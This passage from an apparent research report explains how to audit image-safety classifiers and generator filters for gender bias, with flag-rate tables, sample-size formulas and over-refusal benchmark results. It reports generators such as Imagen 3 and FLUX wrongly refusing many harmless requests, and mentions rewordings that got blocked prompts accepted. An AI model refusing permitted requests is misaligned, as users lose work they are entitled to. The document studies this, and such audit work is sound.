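The tests covered a NudeNet classifier, which gives each picture a single verdict; OpenNSFW2, which is based on a model from Yahoo; and Private Detector, from the dating company Bumble.

| Pictures flagged | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiArt nudes | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| Art removed by platforms | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
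| Pornography | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art but missed 28% of the pornography. Riccio and colleagues concluded that it was more permissive towards nudity in general and no better at recognising art.

The next table splits the WikiArt results by gender and by the period of the work, with the rate for female nudes first.

| Period | NudeNet | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
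|---|---|---|---|
| All works | 8.3% / 5.5% | 35.0% / 35.7% | 7.7% / 4.5% |
| Before 1800 | 10.3% / 8.0% | 50.8% / 42.0% | 9.7% / 7.3% |
| 1800–1850 | 13.4% / 9.8% | 45.5% / 55.7% | 6.2% / 3.3% |
| 1850–1900 | 11.8% / 8.4% | 38.9% / 44.3% | 9.7% / 6.1% |
| 1900–1950 | 7.8% / 3.5% | 36.9% / 34.0% | 8.1% / 2.5% |
| 1950–2000 | 4.9% / 4.2% | 29.8% / 31.0% | 5.6% / 5.6% |
| 2000–2023 | 7.9% / 1.0% | 20.6% / 17.9% | 5.6% / 2.1% |

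Over all periods, the gender gap was statistically significant for NudeNet and Private Detector. OpenNSFW2, the strictest of the three on art, flagged men slightly more often than women overall, but the direction of the gap varied by period.

The figures for individual periods are not very reliable. WikiArt has four times as many female nudes as male ones, and only about 630 male nudes across six periods. The 1.0% for men after 2000 probably represents one or two works.

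All three classifiers agreed on flagging 81 WikiArt pieces. Only six of these showed men and no women, although male nudes make up about a fifth of the collection. Flagging also varied by artist. The 81 included 11 of the 53 works by Zinaida Serebriakova but only 3 of the 54 by Amedeo Modigliani, so a comparison of female and male nudes can also reflect differences between painters.

Riccio and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on art and pornography. All three improved on WikiArt, but they still flagged about 40% of the art that platforms had removed. A CLIP-based method that compared each picture with phrases for art and for pornography flagged only 15% of that art, but it missed 17% of the pornography, four times NudeNet's rate.

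### Newer classifiers

Many safety classifiers are now vision-language models, which process a picture together with written instructions. *Architecture Matters* (Zawadzka and Głomb, 2026) comes closest to repeating the Leu audit on these models. It uses the same labelled part of GCC to compare older similarity-based classifiers with vision-language models that give a verdict and a written reason. Two models were stricter on pictures of men, and two others removed more pictures of women. Reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. The older classifiers all flagged women more often on these photographs, but the direction of the gap now varies from model to model. The published abstract gives no rates, so it doesn't show whether the gaps have become smaller.

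*Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compares three newer tools, Google's ShieldGemma, OpenAI's moderation service and Amazon Rekognition, with human labels on generated pictures. It reports serious weaknesses across content types and suggests that the tools' makers probably trained them mostly on real photographs. The GCC and MSCOCO rates may therefore not apply to image generators, since both collections consist of photographs.

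Some researchers still use old detectors to measure how sexualised pictures are. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) applies a 2018 detector to generated pictures of women and men, while acknowledging that such detectors tend to flag women more. A higher flag rate for women in such a study could come from the generator, the detector or both.

### Running the test today

An auditor with access to a generator's own classifier should test that one. Otherwise, the auditor can choose from several public models. *KidsNanny* (2026) compares NudeNet, Falconsai, Freepik, ShieldGemma 2 and LlavaGuard on 1,054 pictures. ShieldGemma 2's makers had reported an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) of 64.2% on a benchmark of sexual pictures, but *KidsNanny* reports 76.7%. The difference may come from the threshold, the wording of the instructions or the choice of pictures. The auditor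 should therefore record the model version and the exact instructions, and save the raw score for every picture.

An auditor who saves each classifier's scores can separate strictness from bias. *No Safe Dose* (2026) ran four classifiers on one set of generated pictures, and the share they called unsafe ranged from 9.2% to 19.3%. Comparing gender gaps at the default thresholds would mix up differences in strictness with differences in bias. With the saved scores, the auditor can set each threshold so that the classifier flags, say, 2% of all the harmless pictures, and then compare the rates for women and men.

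The test needs harmless pictures of women and men in the same activities and similar clothes, because GCC's mixture of posing women and sporting men left too much unexplained. A measure from *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) helps with the matching. Software divides each person into body skin, face, clothes and hair, and the exposure is:

exposure = body skin / (body skin + face + clothes + hair)

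All four terms are areas in pixels. If a dancer's body skin covers 30,000 pixels and the face, clothes and hair cover 70,000 in total, the exposure is 0.3. The auditor would then look for a male dancer in a similar pose with an exposure near 0.3.

Edited pairs give even tighter control. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) describes 720 pairs made from one collection of face photographs and 632 from another. An editing model changed the person's apparent sex, and people checked the results. Such pairs would directly test whether women's faces trigger flags, as the heat maps suggest. However, the edit could also change makeup, so lipstick might trigger the flag instead. Testing how a classifier treats dancers or bodies would require full-length pairs.

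*Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) describes a method for testing skin tone and body type that lightens or darkens only the skin, or widens only the torso, and leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. Body type is worth testing this way because the Leu audit had no labels for it. The method was first used on models that score how attractive a picture is. On generated faces, the scores seemed to strongly favor lighter skin, but on real photographs the effect almost vanished and changed direction. An audit of an image generator's filter should therefore include both generated pictures and photographs, and report the results separately.

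Measuring a classifier's miss rate requires pictures that break the rule. *SafetyPairs* (2025) provides 3,020 pictures across nine categories, in nearly identical pairs of one safe and one unsafe picture, so a classifier that flags everything in a risky setting will get the safe half wrong. The auditor would still have to label the people by gender. The auditor also should not trust the labels on older collections, because *VMODA* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found inconsistent or disputed labels in five popular benchmarks.

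Bao and colleagues also found a problem specific to vision-language models, which sometimes refuse to classify a picture as pornographic or not. An operator's software may treat a refusal as a block even though the model hasn't flagged the picture, so the auditor should count refusals separately for women and men. These models may also give a different answer on a second try, so the auditor should run each picture several times.

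The number of pictures an auditor needs depends on the gap they want to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false-positive rates of 2% and 1%, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs about 2,300 unpaired pictures in each group. For 0.2% against 0.1%, they need about 23,500. The same applies to every subgroup, so an auditor needs thousands of pictures of darker-skinned women to make a claim about them.

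Testing with matched pairs can take fewer pictures, because only the pairs with different verdicts carry information about the gap. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 pairs, each with one picture of a woman and one of a man. The classifier passes both pictures in 960 pairs and flags both in 10. It flags only the woman's picture in 24 pairs and only the man's in 6. The false positive rates are 3.4% for women and 1.6% for men. If gender made no difference, the 30 split pairs should divide about evenly, and a division at least as uneven as 24 to 6 would occur by chance only about once in 700 tests.

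Even a clear result like this can come from something other than gender. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, 2025) found that tests for gender bias often pick up irrelevant features of the pictures, and recommends publishing a measure of that sensitivity next to the bias score. The auditor could change the background or the lighting in the same 1,000 pairs and count how many verdicts flip. If new lighting flips 100 verdicts, a gap of 18 pictures between women and men could easily come from small differences in how the editing model lit them.

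## Testing a whole generator with matched prompts

An auditor testing a classifier chooses the pictures, but in a test of a whole generator, the generator makes them, and it may draw women and men differently even when the prompts match. Asked for a dancer on a stage, it might give a woman a plunging neckline and a man a plain shirt. OpenAI has found that one of its models produced racy pictures of women that nobody had requested. A filter that blocks more pictures of women may therefore be applying its rule correctly to more revealing pictures.

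The user's harmless request is blocked either way, but developers have to change the generator if it sexualises women and the filter if it misjudges harmless pictures.

### What a block rate is made of

When a filter checks finished pictures, its block rate depends on three numbers:

block rate = share rule-breaking × detection rate + share harmless × false positive rate

The detection rate is the share of rule-breaking pictures that the filter stops, or 100% minus the miss rate. Suppose a filter has a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% for both sexes, and the generator breaks the rule in 4% of its pictures of women and 1% of its pictures of men:

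women: 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.02 = 0.0552, or 5.5%

men: 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288, or 2.9%

The filter blocks pictures of women almost twice as often as pictures of men, although it treats the two sexes identically. But a biased filter could produce the same block rates. Each cell in this table gives the figure for women and then for men.

| Explanation | Rule-breaking pictures | Detection rate | False positive rate | Block rate | Rule-breaking share of returned pictures |
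|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator sexualises women more | 4% / 1% | 90% / 90% | 2% / 2% | 5.5% / 2.9% | 0.42% / 0.10% |
| Filter stops more harmless pictures of women | 1% / 1% | 90% / 90% | 4.67% / 2% | 5.5% / 2.9% | 0.11% / 0.10% |
| Filter misses more sexualised pictures of men | 4% / 4% | 90% / 24% | 2% / 2% | 5.5% / 2.9% | 0.42% / 3.1% |

Unlike block rates alone, the last column can separate these explanations, because it concerns pictures that the filter lets through, which people can look at and rate.

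Blocks are easier to interpret when the filter rejects the text prompt, before the generator has drawn anything. If "a woman practising ballet" is rejected at this stage, a sexualised picture can't be the reason. When every prompt in the test is harmless, the block rate at this stage is the false positive rate, and any gap between "woman" and "man" comes from the text checks or from software that rewrote the prompt before them. An auditor therefore needs to know at which stage each block happened.

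### Two gaps with more than one explanation

In 2023, Garcia and colleagues, whose gender labels the Leu audit used, gave Stable Diffusion 1.4 the captions of 4,614 GCC photographs of people, each as a separate prompt, and ran the safety checker on the results. The checker flagged 36 images. Captions of photographs showing only women made up 35% of the prompts but accounted for 52% of the flags. Garcia and colleagues wrote that they could not tell whether Stable Diffusion made more NSFW images from these captions or the checker was more likely to flag images of women.

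The gap is also uncertain. The published percentages fit a total of 31 flagged pictures, not 36, with 16 from women's captions and 11 from men's. On those counts, the checker flagged 1.0% of the pictures from women's captions and 0.6% of those from men's. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in six. If the five missing pictures all came from men's captions, the counts would be equal, at 16 each.

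The captions did not match either, since the women in GCC pose more often and the men play sports more often. The gender labels also came from the original photographs. Many GCC captions use a neutral word such as "person", and Stable Diffusion tended to draw men for these captions, so some pictures counted under women may have shown men.

*Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, from January 2026, used matched prompts such as "Front photo of a happy Black woman", varying only the adjective, race and gender. The researchers generated 200 pictures for each combination, 26,400 in total, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. In both models, an NSFW detector flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men.

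The researchers took this as a sign of how the generators depict women, but acknowledged that the detector might be biased. They counted the detector's "porn", "hentai" and "sexy" labels. In the Leu audit, NSFW-CNN, which scores categories with the same names, flagged harmless GCC photographs of women six times as often as those of men, even though the audit ignored the "sexy" score. The researchers also saw more bare necks, shoulders and cleavage in the pictures of women. This observation is better evidence about the generators because it doesn't depend on the detector, but it is an overall impression and not a blind count.

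A biased detector can still be useful if somebody has measured its errors separately for each sex on pictures that people have labelled. Rearranging the formula gives:

share rule-breaking = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

Suppose a detector flags 5.5% of a generator's pictures of women and 2.9% of its pictures of men. An auditor who assumes a detection rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% for both sexes will conclude that the generator breaks the rule four times as often for women. If the detector's false positive rate for women is really 4.67%, the generator breaks the rule in 1% of its pictures of each sex.

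### Writing the prompts

Matched prompts differ in only one attribute, as when "a 35-year-old woman practising a split leap in a gym" is paired with the same prompt using "man". Stating an adult age matters because "girls" or "young woman" could trigger blocks meant to protect children. The set should include dancers, gymnasts, swimmers and medical scenes, where harmless pictures show skin or tight clothing. It should also include some scenes with neither, such as people in winter coats, to measure how often the service fails for other reasons.

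The same description can produce different clothing for women and men. In an image of "a swimmer in a swimsuit", a woman will usually have a covered chest and a man a bare one. The auditor can write one version of the prompt that specifies the clothing, such as "a long-sleeved swim shirt and knee-length shorts", and another that leaves it open, as most users would. If a gap between women and men appears only in the open version, clothing is the likely cause.

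Some scenes, such as breastfeeding, have no fair match. The closest comparison is probably the same woman feeding the baby from a bottle. This pair shows whether the filter wrongly blocks breastfeeding, but not whether it treats women worse than men, so the result should be left out of the gender comparison. Medical scenes are easier to match, since a doctor can examine a mole on the shoulder of a woman or a man.

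To test body size and skin tone, the auditor adds the same words, such as "fat", "thin", "dark-skinned" or "light-skinned", to both prompts in a pair. Raters who haven't seen the prompts should then record the perceived gender, skin tone and body size in each picture, to check that the generator followed the added words. If it ignores "fat" more often for women than for men, the returned pictures can't be used to compare results by body size.

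Each scene also needs several wordings. In *API Issue*, the aerobics prompt worked after a user put "A surrealistic image of" in front of it, but a longer version with nearly the same opening failed. Another developer got a prompt accepted by adding that the people were "wearing modern summer clothes, looking happy". These were single tries, so chance may explain the results, but an auditor who uses only one wording per scene could mistake an effect of phrasing for a gender gap. The auditor should also keep the image style constant, because a filter may treat a photograph and a drawing differently.

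### Controlling what the generator receives

Many services rewrite prompts before generating an image. If the rewriter adds "slender" and "elegant" to the woman's prompt and "athletic" to the man's, the prompts no longer match. Developers use OpenAI's *Image generation* tool through a chat model, which automatically revises every prompt. The service returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt". The auditor should save that text for every request.

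According to Google Cloud's *Use prompt rewriter*, developers can switch off the prompt rewriter for Imagen, one of Google's older generators, but it is on by default. An auditor who leaves it on should use short prompts, because the rewritten prompt is shown only when the original had fewer than 30 words. Microsoft did not let customers switch off rewriting for DALL·E 3, and warned that the result varied from one run to the next.

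If the rewriter can be turned off, the auditor can measure its effect by running the whole prompt set with it on and with it off. The auditor can also save the rewritten version of a prompt about a woman, change only the gendered words, and submit both versions with rewriting off. If the gender gap disappears, it came from the words the rewriter added.

Each prompt has to run many times because generators start from random noise, so the same prompt can give a modest picture once and a revealing one the next time. A seed is a number that fixes the starting noise, and using the same seed for both prompts in a pair often gives the two pictures a similar composition. In Imagen, seeds give repeatable results only if the developer turns off the invisible watermark, according to Google Cloud's *Generate deterministic images*.

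The auditor should request one picture at a time. When the developer in *API Issue* asked for six and received only an error, nobody could tell whether the filter had blocked one picture or all six. It also helps to send the requests for pictures of women and men in random order over the same hours, so that an outage or an update affects both equally. The ChatGPT app and the developer service need separate tests, because the same prompt can pass in one and fail in the other.

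### Logging blocks and silent failures

According to OpenAI's *Image generation* guide for developers, a blocked request returns an error with the code "moderation_blocked". The error may include a stage ("input", "output" or, rarely, "unknown") and broad categories such as "sexual" or "violence", but not the classifier's scores. Developers can choose between two levels of strictness, "auto" and "low", so an audit should record which one it used.

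According to Google Cloud's documentation for Gemini, when the model itself refuses a request, it usually replies with a sentence and the service reports the ordinary finishing code, "STOP". Only the separate safety filters produce codes that indicate a block. An auditor who searched the logs for filter codes would therefore miss every refusal by the model.

| What comes back | What probably happened |
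|---|---|
| OpenAI: "moderation_blocked", stage "input" | A check stopped the prompt or an uploaded picture |
| OpenAI: "moderation_blocked", stage "output" | A check stopped the finished picture |
| Gemini: a "BlockedReason" | A filter stopped the prompt |
| Gemini: "IMAGE_SAFETY" or "IMAGE_PROHIBITED_CONTENT" | A filter stopped the response |
| Gemini: "STOP", with text but no picture | The model refused |
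| Either: no picture and no explanation | Unknown |

A result in the last row isn't necessarily a block. A user in the Google developer forum thread *Complex prompt (possible cause) leading to no image with Nano Banana Pro* got "STOP" without a picture and errors about exhausted capacity on the same day, so the service may just have been overloaded. The auditor should repeat such requests later and report the silent failures separately for women and men. If the failures are much more common for women in dance scenes but equally common for both sexes in winter coats, overload is a poor explanation.

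An audit also needs to count blocks in each category separately. Google's support codes distinguish "Sexual" from "Child", and each category has different codes for prompts and pictures. If a filter misclassifies small or slim women as minors, it might block pictures of them under "Child", and an auditor who counted only "Sexual" blocks would miss those cases.

Raters should check whether each returned picture shows what the prompt asked for and whether it breaks the written content rule. The share of returned pictures that break the rule helps to separate the three explanations in the first table. Scores from OpenAI's moderation service could help to decide which pictures to rate first, but they shouldn't replace the raters, because the service may have the bias that the audit is meant to detect.

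### When nobody can see the blocked pictures

With most commercial services, the auditor never sees what the output filter stopped. Suppose an audit requests 10,000 pictures of women and 10,000 of men, with these results:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 552 | 288 |
| Returned and rule-breaking | 40 | 10 |
| Returned and harmless | 9,408 | 9,702 |

If every block was correct, the false positive rate is zero for both sexes. If every block was wrong, it is 552 of 9,960 for women (5.5%) and 288 of 9,990 for men (2.9%). The true rates could lie anywhere between these limits, so even 20,000 pictures don't show which sex has the higher false positive rate.

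The auditor can get further by assuming a detection rate. At 90%, the filter stops nine rule-breaking pictures for each one it misses. The 40 it missed for women then imply 360 correct blocks and 192 wrongful ones, and the 10 it missed for men imply 90 correct blocks and 198 wrongful ones. Both false positive rates are 2%, which suggests that the difference in blocks comes from the generator.

This estimate is uncertain, because random variation in the 40 missed pictures alone could put the false positive rate for women between about 0.7% and 3%. If the detection rate were really 92%, the estimate for women would fall to 1%. The detection rate may also differ between women and men, which is one of the possible biases under investigation.

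Imagen's settings could reveal some of the pictures its filter blocks. Google Cloud's *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* describes three levels of strictness for the filter. An auditor could run every prompt at the most lenient level, then repeat it with the same seed at the default level. If a picture appears only in the first run, the default filter blocked it, and raters can judge it. This works only if the setting changes the filter and not the generator, and it can't reveal pictures that the most lenient level also blocks. Imagen can also return rounded scores for the pictures it passes, including one for "Porn". These would show whether harmless pictures of women come closer to being blocked than those of men.

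### Running an open model's filter separately

With an open model, the auditor can run the generator and the safety checker separately. Stable Diffusion's checker is a separate step after generation, and Rando and colleagues published a notebook that runs it on any picture. The auditor generates the pictures with the checker off, has people label which ones break the rules without knowing the checker's results, and then runs the checker on all of them. The auditor can then directly measure the share of pictures that break the rules, the detection rate and the false positive rate for each sex.

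The three rates then show how much of a gap comes from each cause. Suppose the generator breaks the rule in 3% of pictures of women and 1% of pictures of men, the checker's false positive rate is 3% for women and 2% for men, and its detection rate is 90% for both. The block rates are 5.6% for women and 2.9% for men, a gap of 2.7 points. If the generator also broke the rule in 1% of pictures of women, their block rate would fall to 3.9%. So the generator accounts for about 1.7 points of the gap and the checker for the remaining 1.0.

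The auditor can also run other classifiers on the same saved pictures to see how the gap changes with the classifier while the generator stays fixed. These tests don't measure the filter of a closed service, because its generator produces different pictures. Some of the unfiltered pictures will be explicit, so raters have to agree to see them, and every prompt should clearly describe adults.

### How many pictures a test needs

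For two separate groups, the number of pictures in each is approximately:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power). For rates of 2% and 1%, this gives 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300 pictures per group, the same as in a classifier test. Distinguishing the block rates of 5.5% and 2.9% takes only about 900 per group. But raters would have to look at about 4,000 returned pictures of each sex to distinguish 0.42% from 0.10% and so find out whether the generator is the cause.

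The formula assumes that the pictures are independent, and 20 pictures from one prompt are not. If the filter blocks one picture of a swimmer, it will probably block others from the same prompt. The usual correction divides the number of pictures by:

1 + (m − 1) × r

where m is the number of pictures per prompt and r is the correlation between their verdicts. With 360 prompts for each sex, 20 pictures per prompt and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 2.9, so 7,200 pictures are worth only about 2,500 independent ones. Running 3,600 prompts twice each would give the same total but be worth about 6,500. New prompts are therefore more valuable than extra seeds.

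For matched pairs, the standard method is McNemar's test, which uses only the split pairs. If the filter blocked only the woman's picture in b pairs and only the man's in c pairs, the test calculates:

(b − c)² / (b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Suppose an auditor runs 100 scenes with 20 seeds each, making 2,000 pairs, and the filter blocks only the woman's picture in 46 pairs and only the man's in 24. The result is 22² / 70, or 6.9. A value at least this large would occur by chance about one time in 100 if the pairs were independent.

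But 30 of those 46 pairs might come from two swimming scenes. If none of the 24 did, the other 98 scenes would have 16 pairs in which only the woman's picture was blocked and 24 in which only the man's was. The filter would then block women more often than men in swimming scenes, but not in general. To guard against mistaking one for the other, the auditor can subtract the men's block rate from the women's within each scene and test whether the differences are mostly positive. This method also works for services without seeds, where individual pictures can't be naturally paired.

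Pairing reduces the number of pictures needed only when the two pictures in a pair tend to get the same result. If the filter blocks 2% of one set and 1% of the other, and the results within pairs are unrelated, the auditor needs about 2,300 pairs, which is no improvement on an unpaired test. If the filter blocks both pictures in 0.5% of pairs, at the same overall rates, about 1,570 pairs are enough.

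The swimsuit test by Rando and colleagues exposed a very large error with a much smaller sample. The Stable Diffusion checker blocked 8 of 15 pictures of Donald Trump and none of the pictures of "a man" or "a woman". The researchers did not report how many pictures they made for the other prompts, but if it was also 15 each, a difference of 8 to 0 would occur by chance only about once in 450 tests. Because the model was open, they could also see that the blocked pictures were not explicit.

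The same test can't show that the checker treats women and men equally. If the checker blocks none of n pictures, its true block rate could still be as high as about 3/n, by a rule of thumb based on 95% confidence. With 15 pictures, the checker might block up to 20% of swimsuit pictures of women and 1% of those of men in general, yet block none in the test. Lowering the upper limit to 1% would take about 300 pictures with no blocks.

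### What to report

In *Context Matters*, Luna, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose THUMB cards, a standard form for reporting audits of gender bias in image generators. They presented the cards at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Each card has five parts, which this invented example fills in for a generator that dance schools use to make posters.

| Part of the card | Entry |
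|---|---|
| Context | Dance schools make public posters and web pages |
| Scenario and possible bias | Requests for female dancers fail more often than matched requests for male dancers |
| Example | A returned picture of a man in a leotard, beside the error for the matching request for a woman |
| Possible harms | The filter wrongly blocks harmless pictures of women; the generator sexualises women |
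| Audit method | Matched prompts, blocks logged by stage, blind ratings of returned pictures, a test by scene |

Luna and colleagues recommend stricter checks for riskier uses, following the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act. For classroom pictures, they recommend a light check with a record of the prompts and settings. For police sketches, they recommend reporting the generation settings and the known weaknesses of any detector or raters, and checking that the results hold across seeds and wordings. A filter audit needs all of these for any use, because a different seed or wording can change whether the filter blocks a picture.

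In their cards, Luna and colleagues list the gap in NSFW flags between women and men as a measure of bias, citing Garcia and colleagues, and use it mainly as evidence of degrading or sexualised pictures. But the gap can equally come from a filter that misjudges harmless pictures. That would be a different harm in their scheme, which they call "quality of service", meaning that a system works less well for one group. A card that reports a flag gap should include both explanations and the evidence that separates them. Luna and colleagues have not yet tried the cards out with working auditors.

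For each sex, the report should give the number of requests, blocks at each stage, refusals by the model, silent failures and returned pictures, along with the raters' verdicts on the pictures. It should also include the prompts, any rewritten versions, the model version, the dates and the strictness setting. If the auditor couldn't see the blocked pictures, the report should lead with the gap in block rates between the sexes and give the range of false positive rates that fits the data.

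## What tests of image generators have found

Five studies from 2025 and 2026 counted how often whole image generators refused requests. None compared requests for women with otherwise identical requests for men, or compared dancers or body sizes, so they can't show whether wrongful blocks affect women more. They do show how often generators refuse harmless requests and which requests trigger refusals, and an auditor needs those rates to plan a test for gender differences.

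### Edits to harmless pictures

The newest figures, from November 2026, come from *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, in which Yang, Wu and colleagues tested image editing. They gave four systems 660 pictures from 11 risk categories, including violence, hate and sexual content. Half the pictures in each category were harmless and half broke the rules. Every picture was paired with the same nine instructions, of which three were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three were to hide or blur anything sensitive, and three were to make unsafe changes.

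Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image accepted 65.2% of the edits to harmless pictures in the sexual category, and OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini accepted 60.4%. A perfect system would have accepted 66.7%, because the instruction was unsafe in 90 of the 270 trials (30 pictures with nine instructions each).

The published percentages correspond to 176 accepted edits for Google's model and 163 for OpenAI's. Google's model must therefore have blocked at least 4 of the 180 harmless edits (2%) and OpenAI's at least 17 (9%), even if both refused all 90 unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues don't break the category down further, but across all the harmless pictures, Google's model accepted 13.1% of unsafe edits and OpenAI's accepted 18.5%. If those rates held in the sexual category, the models wrongly blocked about 9% and 19% of harmless edits there. Both models are probably stricter than average about sexual edits,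 which would put each model's true rate between its two estimates.

For all 11 categories together, the rates need less guesswork:

| Edits blocked | Google's model | OpenAI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral edits to harmless pictures | 10.6% | 6.8% |
| Edits that hide sensitive details in harmless pictures | 11.2% | 7.2% |
| Both kinds of edit to everyday photographs | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Edits that hide sensitive details in rule-breaking pictures | 20.2% | 20.5% |

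The everyday photographs are 200 pictures unrelated to the risk categories, taken from another collection. Both models blocked far fewer edits to them than to harmless pictures with a risky theme. Yang and colleagues overstate the difference because the rates they use for comparison, 14.0% and 11.5%, include edits to rule-breaking pictures. When only the harmless pictures with a risky theme are counted, the models blocked 10.9% and 7.0% of edits, still three and ten times the rates for everyday photographs.

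For most subjects, whether the two models accepted an edit depended much more on the instruction than on the picture. In the hate category, OpenAI's model accepted 68.1% of edits to rule-breaking pictures and 65.9% of edits to harmless ones. Sexual content was the clearest exception. OpenAI's model accepted 14.8% of edits to rule-breaking pictures and 60.4% of edits to harmless ones, while Google's accepted 24.4% and 65.2%. If a classifier misjudges pictures of women, the effect on editing is therefore most likely to appear in this category.

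Yang and colleagues did not vary gender or report who appears in the pictures. Their selection method could also have hidden a gender gap, because they chose the harmless pictures that OpenAI's moderation tool scored lowest. If that tool gives harmless pictures of women higher scores, as the older classifiers in the Leu audit did, this selection excluded the pictures most at risk of being wrongly blocked.

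At the block rates found for everyday photographs, an auditor of Google's model would need about 600 independent harmless edits for each sex to detect a doubling of the rate for women, from 3.6% to 7.2%. An auditor of OpenAI's model would need about 3,300 for each sex to detect a doubling from 0.7% to 1.4%. Both companies now offer newer models, whose block rates may be different.

### Neutral prompts about people

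*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) was designed to measure stereotypes in generated pictures, but it also recorded how often generators returned nothing. The researchers used 1,831 neutral prompts, each describing a scene associated with a known stereotype without naming the stereotyped attribute. One prompt, for example, asks for a person sprinting on a track and doesn't mention race. They requested three pictures for each prompt, or 5,493 in total.

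Nano Banana 2, a Google model, returned no picture for 21.2% of these requests. GPT Image 2, the OpenAI model that blocked the aerobics show, failed on 18 of them (0.3%). Most people would consider the prompts harmless. Few of them involve bare skin or tight clothing, so OpenAI's low rate doesn't contradict the complaints about leotards and party dresses.

Nano Banana 2 failed on 44.0% of requests in the race category, 29.9% in religion and 19.0% in profession. Dai and colleagues give no failure rate for the 370 prompts about gender stereotypes, but their other figures imply that it was at most about 13%. Race, religion and profession account for about 1,020 of the 1,165 missing pictures, and the rate would be 13% if all the rest came from gender prompts.

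Even that rate would not be a comparison of women with men, because a prompt belongs to the gender category on the basis of the stereotype behind it, and some prompts in the category mention only one sex. The 44.0% for race has the same limitation. It shows that Nano Banana 2 often fails when a prompt touches on race or nationality, but not whether it refuses pictures of Black people more often than pictures of white people.

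Some of the failures may not be safety blocks. One prompt that always failed asked for Bangladesh's social environment toward women, which reads more like an essay topic than an image request. When the researchers tried such prompts in Google's app, Nano Banana 2 returned text, which may have been a refusal or an attempt to answer the prompt as a question. Another prompt that always failed asked for a bartender "being described" after taking an order. Dai and colleagues blame the combination of a word for a group of people with a request for a description. They don't report the service's finishing codes, which could have identified the requests that a separate filter stopped.

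Nano Banana 2 refused 245 prompts on all three tries, which accounts for 735 of the missing pictures. The other 430 came from prompts that produced at least one picture on another try. An auditor who ran each prompt only once could therefore see a woman's request fail and the matching man's request succeed by chance.

The 21.2% is not a rate for ordinary users either, because Dai and colleagues started with 4,705 scenes and kept only those in which another generator, Alibaba's Qwen-Image, tended to draw the stereotype. This favours prompts about sensitive associations, which a cautious model may also be more likely to refuse.

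The benchmark could support a better test of gender than the one its creators ran. Every neutral prompt comes with two explicit versions that name opposite attributes, such as a man and a woman working as movers. Dai and colleagues ran these versions only on Qwen-Image and Stable Diffusion 3. An auditor could send the pairs that contrast women with men to Nano Banana 2 and GPT Image 2 and count the blocks.

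In scenes where Qwen-Image always drew the stereotype by default, it followed 97% of the requests that agreed with the stereotype but only 54% of those that contradicted it. When asked for a woman working as a mover, it drew a man every time. Errors like this could distort a comparison of how often filters block pictures of men and women. If a generator drew women when asked for male ballet dancers, some of the blocks recorded for men would actually be for pictures of women, and the gap between the sexes would look smaller than it is.

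### Harmless prompts that look risky

*OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that directly measures wrongful blocks, called "over-refusal" in the paper. It contains 4,600 harmless prompts in nine categories, including sexual content, violence and privacy. The prompts for seven of the categories began as questions for chatbots that sound dangerous but aren't. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, turned each question into requests for pictures and added variations. For violence and discrimination, where the original questions were too mild or too odd, the model wrote new prompts from instructions and examples.

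The same model then removed prompts that it classified as harmful. Cheng and colleagues checked 100 prompts in each category by hand and, in the sexual category, agreed with 97% of the "harmless" labels. After deleting near-duplicates, they sent every remaining prompt eight times to Chameleon, a cautious open model from Meta, and discarded the prompts that it rarely or never refused. The final set therefore consists of harmless prompts that Chameleon had already refused, and the refusal rates on it are much higher than ordinary users would see.

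The researchers also measured how often the generators refused harmful prompts. They had Gemini write a harmful version of each prompt in a sample of 1,800, and 1,785 remained after filtering. The table shows the share of prompts that each generator refused.

| Generator | Harmless, sexual category | Harmful, sexual category | Harmless, all nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagen 3 (Google) | 68.0% | 100% | 29.1% |
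| FLUX1.1 Pro (Black Forest Labs) | 62.0% | 99.5% | 35.9% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100% | 51.7% |
| DALL-E 3 through the developer service | 34.0% | 98.5% | 18.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 7.5% | 16.5% | 2.0% |

Imagen 3 and FLUX refused nearly twice as many harmless sexual-category prompts as DALL-E 3 did, although all three stopped almost every harmful one. FLUX's rate reflects its strictest setting, which the researchers chose. Stable Diffusion refused few prompts of any kind, harmless or harmful. Its only filter in this test was a CLIP-based checker that ran on the finished images.

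Some of these refusals could have been correct if a harmless prompt led to an explicit picture. Three vision-language models rated none of the sexual-category pictures returned by Imagen or DALL-E 3's developer service as harmful, but they could not rate the blocked ones. Stable Diffusion provides the best clue because it returned nearly everything, and the raters judged only 6% of its results harmful. Other generators produce different pictures, but explicit pictures seem unlikely to explain most of a 62% or 68% refusal rate.

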